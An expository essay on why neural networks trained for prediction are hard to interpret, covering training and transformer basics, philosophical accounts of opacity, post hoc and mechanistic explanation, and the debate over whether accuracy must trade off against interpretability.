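# Why neural networks trained for prediction become black boxes, and how far interpretability can open them

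## Black boxes and the argument that training for prediction creates them

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose steps in between they cannot follow. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and some credit scoring, are the usual example today. They are an unusual kind of black box because nothing in them has to be hidden. An engineer can print every number a network contains and still not know why it refused a particular loan. One explanation is the way networks are trained. Engineers build a network by scoring its predictions, and the score does not measure whether a person could follow how the network reached them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

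### How a network computes and learns

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It holds past records, each with the applicant's income, debts and missed payments, and a note of whether the borrower repaid. A network for this job is a mathematical function built out of many small ones, its neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds the results together with a constant, the bias, and passes the total through a simple function σ:

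a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a neuron has income and debt as inputs, both in tens of thousands, with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 2. For an income of 4 and a debt of 3, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. A common choice of σ leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is 1. If the debt rises to 5, the total falls to −1 and the activation becomes zero.

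Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the applicant's record, each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the prediction, such as a 0.6 probability of repayment. The engineers choose how many neurons there are and how they connect. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) explains that this choice only fixes a family of possible functions. Training selects one of these functions by setting the weights.

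To do that it needs a number to lower, the loss. One standard loss is the average squared error over the n past records,

L(w) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

where f(xᵢ) is the network's prediction for record i and yᵢ is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 0.6 for someone who did repay adds (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to the sum. Gradient descent then changes all the weights at once:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

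The gradient ∇L(w) lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The computer starts from random weights and repeats the step many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of records each time.

After training, the engineers test the network on records they held out. In the routine Stein and Raidl describe, they usually accept the network if it predicts those records well. Otherwise, they adjust settings such as the learning rate and train it again. Like the loss, this final check measures how well the network predicts.

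A language model learns from text in the same way. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the text is "the bank approved the loan" and the network gave "loan" a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5 it would be about 0.69. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

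Both cases are prediction-first training, which adjusts a network only to lower its prediction error and does not reward internals that a person can follow. Developers then train most language models further, using rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model more likely to give answers that human raters prefer, or that a second model trained on their ratings scores highly. Other rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. The aim is now a good answer rather than the correct next word, but the rewards are still based on the model's output. This is true even when developers reward the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because that text is also output.

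### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 with a few parts that matter for everything researchers have since tried to reverse-engineer. For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a list of learned numbers that stands for the token. Every layer then reads the stream and adds something to it, in two steps:

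h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information between positions. Several heads work in parallel, each computing a query, a key and a value at every position. The better one position's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value the head copies to the first position. In "the applicant had missed two payments, so the bank refused her", a head could carry information about the applicant to the word "her". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step is a small network of the kind the bank used. It works on each position separately, and its hidden layer is typically much wider than the stream. A "neuron" in a language model generally means one unit of that hidden layer. As a rough summary, Barez and colleagues say that attention mostly routes and combines information, while the MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts.

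Since every part only adds to the stream, the stream at the last layer equals the starting embedding plus the sum of all the contributions. (The equations leave out normalisation steps, which rescale the stream.) This helps anyone trying to analyse a transformer, because it splits the computation into pieces. However, it does not explain what the pieces mean, and each piece depends on what the earlier layers added.

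### Kinds of opacity

Opacity is the degree to which people cannot follow how a system gets from input to output, even with full access to it. This definition excludes two other problems that people also call opacity. A bank may keep its model secret, and disclosure would solve that. Or an applicant may lack the expertise to understand what the bank discloses, and then an expert can help. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* sets both aside to concentrate on the opacity that troubles the skilled people who build and use a system. The bank's own engineers face this kind even when they can see every weight. Creel adopts Jenna Burrell's 2016 explanation of how it arises in machine learning, which is a mismatch between optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

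The philosophical term "epistemically opaque" predates the current wave of neural networks. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements. A process that is opaque only in the weaker sense may become less so as people learn more about it. The weaker definition also leaves room for dispute over which elements are relevant, since one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to write down. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose computations he thought were too fast and too complex for any group of people to reproduce or understand in practice.

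Creel doubts that speed has much to do with opacity. Nobody needs to follow a calculation in real time, and one can always trace a program's path afterwards. But the tracing may take longer than a lifetime, and someone who finished it might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects instead to Humphreys locating opacity in the limits of the observer, and argues that some of the opacity of simulations and machine learning has other sources. If he is right, better engineers would not be enough to remove it.

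Creel divides transparency into three kinds, according to what a person knows. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware with particular data. A person can have any one of these without the others. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this.

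Creel notes that, given a neural network's weights and an input, one could work out the response of every neuron and so predict the output. In a sense, then, people know how the algorithm is implemented in the code, at least for smaller networks. They still lack functional transparency. They know the *learning* algorithm, gradient descent, because they wrote it, but they do not understand the algorithm that the network has *learned*. They cannot tell why it classifies correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

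Stein and Raidl draw a related distinction between two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity is ignorance of what a network has learned, meaning which patterns in the world its function encodes. Learning opacity is ignorance of how the network came to learn it. One example of learning opacity is grokking, in which a network that has long since memorised its training examples rather suddenly begins to get new ones right. Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties of training: small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update depends on the results of earlier updates, and the whole course depends on the training data. Removing these properties would change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible. Because training produces the finished function, they expect that a better understanding of training would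 also help explain the function. The argument about prediction-first training mainly concerns prediction opacity.

### Three routes to understanding a loan decision

An applicant earns 38,000 a year, has held the same job for six years and has missed two payments in the past year. The bank refuses her, and she asks why.

The bank could have used an interpretable model, one built or organised so that a person can follow how it produces its output. One example is a points card with 2 points for an income above 30,000, 1 point for five years in the same job, minus 2 for each missed payment, and approval at a total of zero or more. She scores 2 + 1 − 4 = −1. Anyone can check the sum and see that with one missed payment she would have scored 1 and got the loan. The card is the whole procedure, so it needs no separate explanation. Networks can also be designed to be somewhat more interpretable.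 Barez and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Concept bottleneck models force the computation through concepts that people chose in advance. In the other approach, designers constrain the network's structure, for example by keeping most connections at zero, and leave the concepts for training to find.

If the bank used an ordinary network, it can turn to a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate procedure or the model itself produces after training. Creel's example is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. LIME queries the network from outside. It makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, notes what the network predicts for each, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The bank can then tell the applicant that missed payments counted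 most against her, but that statement describes the linear model, which approximates the network's predictions for records close to hers. Creel makes this point about medical diagnosis systems, saying that they weigh hundreds or thousands of small factors and that the reasons LIME offers a doctor were not already there in a form people could read. A chatbot's written reason for its answer is also a post hoc explanation, though it is produced very differently.

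Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. The bank's engineers might find a group of neurons whose activations rise with the number of missed payments. That is only a correlation, so they would switch the group off, which is called ablation, and see whether the refusal turns into an approval, for her and for other applicants. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic if it engages with the model's internals and makes causal claims that rest on such interventions. Success would bring some of what Creel calls functional transparency. The engineers could report, for example, that the network adds up missed payments and gives less weight to old ones. But the work is slow and expensive, and it may find one pathway and miss others. Single neurons also often respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation for this is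 superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

The routes overlap somewhat. Researchers can also apply attribution methods, which score how much each input influenced an output, to a network's inner layers, and can follow them with an ablation. The applicant still gets something quite different from each route: a sum she can redo, an approximation of the network near her own case, or a tested claim about part of the network.

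### The argument in four premises

The case that prediction-first training makes networks opaque has four premises.

1. The loss scores outputs alone.
2. Where predicting well and being interpretable conflict, training gives up interpretability.
3. The conflict sharpens as networks grow and improve.
4. An explanation made afterwards does not remove the opacity.

If all four premises hold, networks trained this way will be opaque wherever the conflict arises, the best predictors will be the most opaque, and nobody will be able to fix this after training. The first premise isn't enough to show this. A loss that doesn't measure interpretability could still produce interpretable networks if they happened to predict best, just as a race judged only on time can favor runners with good style if good style is faster. The argument therefore needs a real conflict between prediction and interpretability.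 The statistician Leo Breiman thought such a conflict was common, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks it is largely a myth.

The formulas for the loss contain only predictions and correct answers, so anyone disputing premise 1 would have to find a pressure towards order elsewhere in ordinary training. It could come, for example, from the architecture, from the penalties on large weights that engineers often add to the loss, or from gradient descent, which may reach some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. If evidence showed that these reliably produce internals people can follow, the premise would still be true of the formula but misleading about training. A network that its designers trained to be interpretable would not be a counterexample, because its training is no longer prediction-first.

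Premise 2 is conditional, so it can be challenged in two ways. A direct counterexample would be a network that settled on an interpretable solution even though the same training could have reached an opaque one with lower loss. The other way is to show that the condition is rarely met. If, for many kinds of data, someone finds an interpretable model that predicts as well as the best network, the premise may still be true, but it will rarely apply.

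Premise 3, that networks become harder to explain as they grow larger or more accurate, needs to be tested by measurement. The premise would be weaker if larger or more accurate networks were as easy to explain as smaller or less accurate ones, or easier, by the same measure. Size and accuracy need separate tests, because longer training can improve a network without adding neurons. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it may widen as models scale. Premise 3 is a stronger claim, because the gap could widen even if each network were no harder to explain than the last, as long as abilities grew faster than understanding.

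How hard premise 4 is to refute depends on what counts as removing opacity. If a person must know every relevant element of the process, as in Humphreys's definition, almost no explanation is enough, so the premise is hard to refute but not very interesting. Creel holds that partial transparency can be enough for a particular goal. By that standard, explanations would count against the premise if they accurately predicted what the network does with new applicants and what it does when engineers switch parts of it off. The accuracy required depends on the purpose. An applicant who wants to know what to change before she applies again needs an explanation that is accurate for cases similar to her own. An engineer who has to rule out a dangerous behaviour on every possible input needs far more, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, tests of behaviour can confirm that a capability is present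 but cannot verify that it is absent.

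## Whether a more accurate model must be less interpretable

Premise 2 applies only where accuracy and interpretability conflict. Statisticians were arguing about how often they do long before deep networks became common.

### Breiman's forests and Shmueli's two goals

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. By his estimate, about 98% assume a form for the process behind the data, such as a linear equation plus random noise, and draw conclusions from the fitted coefficients. The other 2% treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on cases held back from the fitting. Breiman had joined the minority during thirteen years as a consultant. In one project, he built a decision tree to tell from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer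 determines the next question. The fitting procedure selected the questions from 1,500 candidates based on chemistry, using data from 25,000 compounds, and the tree was right about 95% of the time.

Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability. When he showed a tree of trial delays to a group of Colorado judges, one recognised the slow district at once. He gave trees only a B for prediction. A random forest predicts better by growing 50 or 100 trees, each on a randomly altered copy of the data and with a random choice of variables at every question, and taking their most common answer. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, since nobody can follow a hundred trees at once. The table shows test errors, in percent, for five of the ten datasets he used.

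| Data | Single tree | Forest | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (256 pixel values) | 17.1 | 6.2 | 10.9 |
| Letters (16 variables) | 12.4 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
| Types of glass (9 variables) | 30.4 | 22.0 | 8.4 |
| Breast cancer (9 variables) | 5.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Diabetes (8 variables) | 25.3 | 24.2 | 1.1 |

Breiman concluded that "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors" and called this the Occam dilemma. He advised pursuing accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

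One of Breiman's examples shows how that advice can shrink the gap. He wanted to predict which of 155 hepatitis patients would survive, using 19 variables for each. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, had an error of 17.4%, and a random forest had 12.3%. Breiman then scrambled one variable at a time to see how much the forest's error rose. Two closely correlated variables stood out, though neither had looked important from the regression's coefficients. When he ran logistic regression again on just one of them, its error was 15.7%, lower than with all 19. Choosing a better interpretable model therefore closed about a third of the gap with the black box, although the exact figures are uncertain with so few patients.

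Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, drew a different distinction, between predicting and explaining. By explaining she means testing a causal theory about the world, not understanding how a model works. She argues that the two goals lead to different models from the start. In one explanatory study, economists used 461 eBay coin auctions to find out what affects the final price. They left out the number of bidders because it depends on the bidders' own choices and would have distorted the estimated effects. Someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction would want to know how many people had bid so far.

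Shmueli's other main example is the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars for predicting film ratings at least 10% better than the company's own system. Leading teams compressed the table of ratings into numerical factors that had no ready interpretation, and blended many models. One team found that adding actors and directors did not improve a well-tuned system, although anyone trying to explain people's taste in films would need that information. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, so a model can have a lot of both or little of either.

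### What a wider class of models guarantees

Part of the trade-off can be proved. Let R(f) be the expected loss of a model f on new cases. Let F be a restricted class of models, such as all points cards with at most five rules, and let G be a wider class that contains every model in F. Then

min R(g) over g in G ≤ min R(f) over f in F

The best model in F is also in G, so the best model in G cannot do worse. If people count only the models in F as interpretable, requiring interpretability can never lower the best achievable loss and may raise it.

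This is weaker than it may sound. The two sides can be equal, and they are whenever the restricted class already contains a best possible model. The inequality also compares the best members of each class, and nobody has those. Engineers have a model f̂ that they fitted to a limited number of records, and its expected loss has two parts:

R(f̂) = (loss of the best model in the class) + (extra loss from limited data)

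The extra loss arises because the fitted model partly reflects chance patterns in the particular records used to fit it. A flexible class of models can match more of these patterns, so its extra loss is often larger.

Suppose that the best points card for a bank's loans is wrong on 12% of applicants and the best model in a flexible class is wrong on 10%. With 500 past loans, limited data adds 1 percentage point to the card's error and 5 to the flexible model's, so the card is more accurate, with 13% error against 15%. With 100,000 loans, limited data adds almost nothing to the card's error and about 0.2 points to the flexible model's, so the flexible model is more accurate, with 10.2% error against 12%. The flexible model becomes the more accurate one when limited data adds less than two points more to its error than to the card's. The same bank could therefore be right to use the card in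 its first year and the flexible model ten years later, with more data.

Shmueli makes a similar point with squared error, where the expected error on a new case splits into three terms:

expected error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂)

Var(Y) is noise that no model can remove. Bias is the error from using the wrong form of model, and Var(f̂) measures how much the fitted model would change with a different sample. Someone testing a theory wants the lowest possible bias, while someone predicting can accept more bias if the variance falls by more.

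For this reason a model that is known to be wrong can predict better than the correct one. Shmueli takes a case in which the true equation has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and an analyst leaves out x₂. The shorter equation predicts better on average if

σ² > β₂² × S

where σ² is the variance of the noise, β₂ is the true effect of x₂, and S adds up, over all records, the squared part of x₂ that x₁ does not predict. Take σ² = 1 and β₂ = 0.1, and let each record contribute 0.5 to S on average. The shorter equation then predicts better with fewer than 200 records and worse with more. Noisy outcomes, weak effects, overlapping inputs and small samples all favour the shorter equation.

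But flexible models do not always need a lot of data. Averaging many trees cancels much of the variance, and Breiman got a low error from a random forest trained on only 81 patients, with 4,682 gene measurements each. Neural networks can also have more weights than training examples and still predict new cases well. So the extra 5 points in the bank example are an assumption that someone would have to check for each method and dataset.

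### Rudin's objection and the many good models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful quantities such as age or income. She says that simple models often do about as well on such data as random forests and deep networks, once the inputs are well prepared.

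One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a list of three if-then rules based only on age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. Another example comes from her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the records included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and fixing them improved performance much more, and the most accurate final models were sparse ones with meaningful inputs.

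The grid example is a reply to the usual test for a trade-off, which runs several algorithms once on the same data. In practice analysts can go back and improve the data, and an interpretable model makes it easier to see what needs improving. Rudin also objects to concluding that interpretable models are inaccurate by comparing a 2018 deep network with CART, a tree-growing method from 1984. The single tree in Breiman's table was grown with CART, so some of the accuracy gaps he reports may be due to an old method of growing trees.

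Her more general argument rests on what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty for a linear equation. Breiman observed that many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error, while each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set of a class F as

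R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

L̂(f) is the share of the training records that f gets wrong, f̂ is the model in F with the fewest errors, and θ is how far a model's error rate can exceed that of f̂ while the model still counts as nearly as good. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that fall within this margin, including f̂. Suppose F contains 10,000 points cards and the best is wrong on 12% of records. If 300 of the cards, including the best, are wrong on at most 13%, then the ratio for θ = 0.01 is 300/10,000, or 0.03.

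If many models are nearly as good as the best, it is more likely that at least one of them is simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves a version of this under certain assumptions. Intuitively, if simple models are scattered throughout a wider class, a large enough region of good models must contain one. People could then know that a good simple model exists before finding it.

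Semenova and colleagues argue in four steps that noise is a big part of why the set would be large.

The argument starts with the effect of noise on the loss. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and someone then flips each label in the data with probability 0.2. The model's measured error rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The loss on each case is either 0 or 1, so its variance is e(1 − e), where e is the error rate. The variance therefore rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

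The higher variance makes training error a worse predictor of error on new cases. Semenova and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between these two errors. For n records and a finite class of models, the bound contains a term proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² is the largest variance of the loss among the good models.

Analysts notice this problem when they test on held-out data, and they respond by choosing a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this process on four real datasets by adding noise and selecting the depth of a decision tree based on held-out performance. The more noise they added, the shallower the selected trees became.

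Finally, the simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio. They found this on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under some further assumptions. As the depth limit increases, the number of bad trees grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones. Good models are therefore relatively common among shallow trees, so an analyst who has moved to shallow trees may find an even simpler good model.

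This fits many decisions about people. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on whether she later falls ill or loses her job, which no application form can record. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy. Breiman's diabetes data look like an example, since even the forest was wrong on 24% of cases and beat the tree by only 1.1 points. His glass data fit less well, because the forest was wrong on 22% of cases but still beat the tree by 8.4 points. A high error rate can also come from having few samples and many classes, and the glass data have only 214 samples across six classes.

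The bound also has n, the number of records, in the denominator, so noise is a problem for a flexible class mainly when records are limited. A lender with many millions of noisy records could still gain from a more flexible model if the simple class misses a real pattern. Large Rashomon sets are also not guaranteed. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that most real tabular datasets seem to show a large Rashomon effect, but that it is easy to construct cases where the set is extremely small.

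Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had already objected that Rudin gives no independent reason to expect large Rashomon sets in every domain, or simple models inside them. The work on noise gives such a reason for noisy tables but not for other kinds of data. They also point out that a decision tree is interpretable only while it is small. A tree with fine enough distinctions to match a network might have thousands of branches. Even if a small and accurate tree exists, finding the best tree is computationally hard (NP-hard), so the search may take far too long.

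### How large the gap is on tables of data

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* summarises a study that compared simple models with black boxes on nearly 100 classification datasets, covering subjects such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. On almost 70% of them, a simple model, such as a small tree or a short linear formula, was as accurate as a black box. On the rest, using a simple model meant losing some accuracy. The article also mentions an earlier loan-default model that ordinary bank customers could understand and that was just under 1% less accurate than an equivalent black box. Even 1% may be worth a lot of money to a lender, but statistics can't settle whether that justifies giving up a model that applicants can check.

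More recent benchmarks have tested a wider range of interpretable models. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, and seven on 79 two-class classification datasets, all from real applications. They tuned each method and tested it on four held-out portions of each dataset in turn, which took more than 700,000 training runs.

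For predicting numbers, two kinds of model came out ahead fairly consistently. Explainable boosting machines are additive models, which in their basic form predict with

f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

where each g is a curve learned from the data. A person can plot the curve for income, say, and read off how much it adds at 38,000 a year. Symbolic regression searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data. For classification, no method was reliably best, and the measured properties of a dataset did not help much in predicting which one would win.

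Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with one another, so their results do not measure the accuracy gap between those methods and the best black box. The results do suggest that this gap depends heavily on which interpretable method a study uses, at least in regression, so a study that tries only linear regression may overstate the accuracy lost to interpretability. Billa and colleagues cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive models, as strong evidence against a general trade-off. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Lovo and colleagues and by Atrey and colleagues, for the similar view that carefully tuned interpretable models can sometimes match black boxes and that accuracy does not always fall steadily as interpretability rises.

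Billa and colleagues found that methods which explicitly search for sparse models take significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". Crook and colleagues had already argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability should include time. With a fixed deadline, a team may have to choose between a black box that works now and a readable model that does not yet work as well. With another six months, the team might get the readable model to work as well as the black box. They add that a fair comparison would give the same six months to a team trying to understand the black box, which Rudin does not consider.

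### Why images and text are different

A lender's table already contains much of what matters for predicting repayment, because people decided long ago to record income, debts and missed payments. A photograph contains only brightness values. In Breiman's digit data, each image is a 16 × 16 grid of pixels, and the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing without the others. Moving a digit slightly to the left changes most of the values near its edges, but it is still the same digit. A rule such as "add 2 points if pixel 137 is dark" is therefore nearly useless for recognizing digits, even though it is easy to read.

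A single word means more than a single pixel, but its effect on a prediction still depends on the words around it. "Missed" counts against an applicant in "she missed two payments" and in her favour in "she has never missed a payment". A model that gave each word a fixed number of points would get one of these wrong. To get both right, it would need inputs for combinations of words, and the number of possible combinations quickly becomes enormous.

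People tried for decades to design better inputs by hand. Breiman describes how Amit and Geman defined many thousands of small geometric features for recognising handwritten digits and grew more than 1,000 decision trees on them. The trees had an error rate of 0.7%, close to the limit of human performance. A person could probably describe any one feature, but nobody could follow how thousands of them combined across all the trees.

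Crook and colleagues take this history as evidence that some domains contain patterns too complex for simple models. In image recognition and language, hand-made features did not perform well enough, and deep networks did better by learning their own. This happened even in tasks people understand intuitively, such as reading. Crook and colleagues suggest that people reason at a higher level than pixels or tokens and cannot easily spell out the steps in between. They also suggest that larger language models improved because they could learn subtle dependencies that help predict the next word but are hard to state simply.

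Good simple models may exist that no one has found, since fewer people now look for them. Rudin complains that researchers learn deep learning and not interpretable modelling. For language, though, the evidence against such models is much stronger than the evidence for them, as no one has produced a points card or short formula that performs anywhere near as well as a modern language model. For images, Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains and that interpretability is harder to define, but she thinks designers can add some forms of it without losing accuracy.

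One method she has in mind builds the reasoning style into a deep network. Grote and Buchholz's *Shaking up the dogma* describes networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes learned in training, much as a radiologist might say that one lesion's edge resembles another's. A version for breast scans came close to the best available accuracy. The model is still a deep network, so a doctor can follow the comparison but not how the network computed the similarity. Text has no short list of meaningful inputs to start from, so attempts to train sparse transformers for it also change the network itself.

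### What people mean by accurate and interpretable

Grote and Buchholz say they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability trade off in general. The result about wider classes of models is a proof only after someone has decided which models count as interpretable, and that depends on the field and the purpose, whereas accuracy has a fairly precise definition. In their account, a real trade-off exists only when two desirable properties cannot both be had and the choice between them is hard. The first condition fails for predicting arrests, where Rudin's three rules could give courts both accuracy and interpretability. The second fails for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its predictions are hypotheses that biologists can check by experiment, so Grote and Buchholz think it is clearly right to prefer accuracy for now.

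The AlphaFold case shows that people may reasonably accept opacity, but the model is still opaque, so the case does not count against premise 2. If anything, it is an example in which the condition was met and developers chose prediction.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) distinguishes a model's interpretability from its explainability. A model is interpretable if someone can understand or approximate how it gets from input to output. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable in this sense if the gravitational constant had the wrong value. A model is explainable if someone can connect its structure to existing scientific knowledge. In the paper's account, a more interpretable model may be less expressive, while a more explainable one may be less adaptable. A short formula from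 symbolic regression could be easy to interpret but hard to explain if no physicist knew why it worked.

How accuracy is defined can matter as much. Kumar considers using a network with one hidden layer to imitate a decision tree. The network produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Accuracy can mean getting every decision right or, more strictly, having the score itself match the tree's output, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary.

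Suppose a decision tree uses only income and approves anyone with an income above 3. A model could instead use a score that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a width ε centred on 3, and approve anyone whose score is above ½. It would make every decision correctly, whatever the width. Kumar measures complexity by the total change in slope. The slope here goes from 0 to 1/ε and back to 0, so the complexity is 2/ε. This is 2 for a width of 1 and 200 for a width of 0.01, and it grows without limit as the score approaches the tree's sudden jump. Kumar proves that the jump also has infinite complexity with more inputs, but that a smooth score of finite complexity can still reproduce the decisions exactly for a box-shaped region. In these cases, accuracy conflicts with simplicity only if it means matching the tree's score rather than making the right decisions.

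However, Kumar's measure of simplicity is a strange proxy for interpretability. It gives infinite complexity to "approve if income is above 3", a rule that anyone can read. The result is better evidence of how hard it is for a smooth network to copy a sharp rule than of which of the two to choose. It does undermine one assumption behind the proof of the trade-off, because a class of networks with a limit on this kind of complexity does not include the trees. That class is more flexible than the trees in some ways and less flexible in others, so neither has to be more accurate.

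People also may not benefit from interpretable models in the way the debate assumes. Grote and Buchholz discuss an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which participants found a simple model easier to follow but did not make better decisions with it and were no better at correcting its mistakes. Grote and Buchholz are cautious about such results because these experiments usually recruit students or online workers with no expertise and little at stake. A loan officer who had used the same points card for years might do better.

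A network is usually the only serious option for images and text, but there may still be a choice among networks. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on the same simple data, starting from different random weights each time. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data. Some of those solutions may have been easier to follow than others, but test error gave him no reason to prefer the easier ones.

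## What the training objective rewards and what it leaves open

Breiman's 32 solutions suggest that the loss alone need not determine a network's internal structure. Linear algebra shows how much the loss can leave undetermined in a very simple kind of network.

### The same predictions from different neurons

Take a network with two layers and no function σ, so that each neuron passes on its weighted total unchanged. Its prediction for an input x is W₂W₁x, where the matrix W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ holds the weights out of it. For any rotation R,

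W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)

because R⁻¹ undoes R. The network on the right has different weights and different hidden activations, yet it makes the same prediction for every possible input. No loss based on predictions can tell the two apart.

Suppose the first hidden unit equals an applicant's income, the second equals her number of missed payments, and the output is the first minus twice the second. With an income of 4 and one missed payment, her activations are 4 and 1 and her score is 2. The rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) changes the first unit to 0.6 × income + 0.8 × missed payments and the second to −0.8 × income + 0.6 × missed payments. Her activations are now 3.2 and −2.6. The output weights change from 1 and −2 to −1 and −2, so her score is −3.2 + 5.2, which is still 2. An engineer could easily label the units of the original network, but each unit of the rotated one is a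 mixture with no obvious name.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that any invertible matrix can replace R, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. In one demonstration, they chose weights so that the hidden activations for a set of items formed the outline of an elephant when plotted, while the network still solved its task perfectly.

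They also worked out that requiring robustness to noise in the *weights* reduces this freedom, as does choosing the solution with the smallest weights. Low error on new cases and robustness to noise in the inputs do not reduce it, so testing on held-out records cannot reveal which version an engineer has. In the smallest-weight solution, the training data determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer. The usual penalty on large weights may push ordinary training somewhat toward this solution. But the solution can still be rotated, and rotation was enough to scramble the loan example.

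Most real networks apply a function σ between layers, which removes most of this freedom. With ReLU, a common choice that turns negative totals into zero, the original loan network still gives the applicant a score of 2, but the rotated network now has activations of 3.2 and 0 and gives a score of −3.2. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons before it is different from mixing them afterwards. Only two kinds of linear remixing of a layer leave the outputs unchanged for every input. They are reordering the neurons, and multiplying everything going into a neuron by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither changes which inputs make a neuron respond.

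This gives individual neurons a special status. In a linear network, the units are an arbitrary choice of axes, and another choice would work just as well. In a ReLU network, each neuron has its own threshold, which gives researchers some reason to hope that it represents something meaningful. But a neuron can still respond to a mixture of features, and superposition favours such mixtures because it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. In a transformer, only the neurons in the hidden layer of the MLP step have this special status. No activation function acts directly on the residual stream, so, ignoring normalisation, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every weight that reads from it or writes to it, and get the same outputs.

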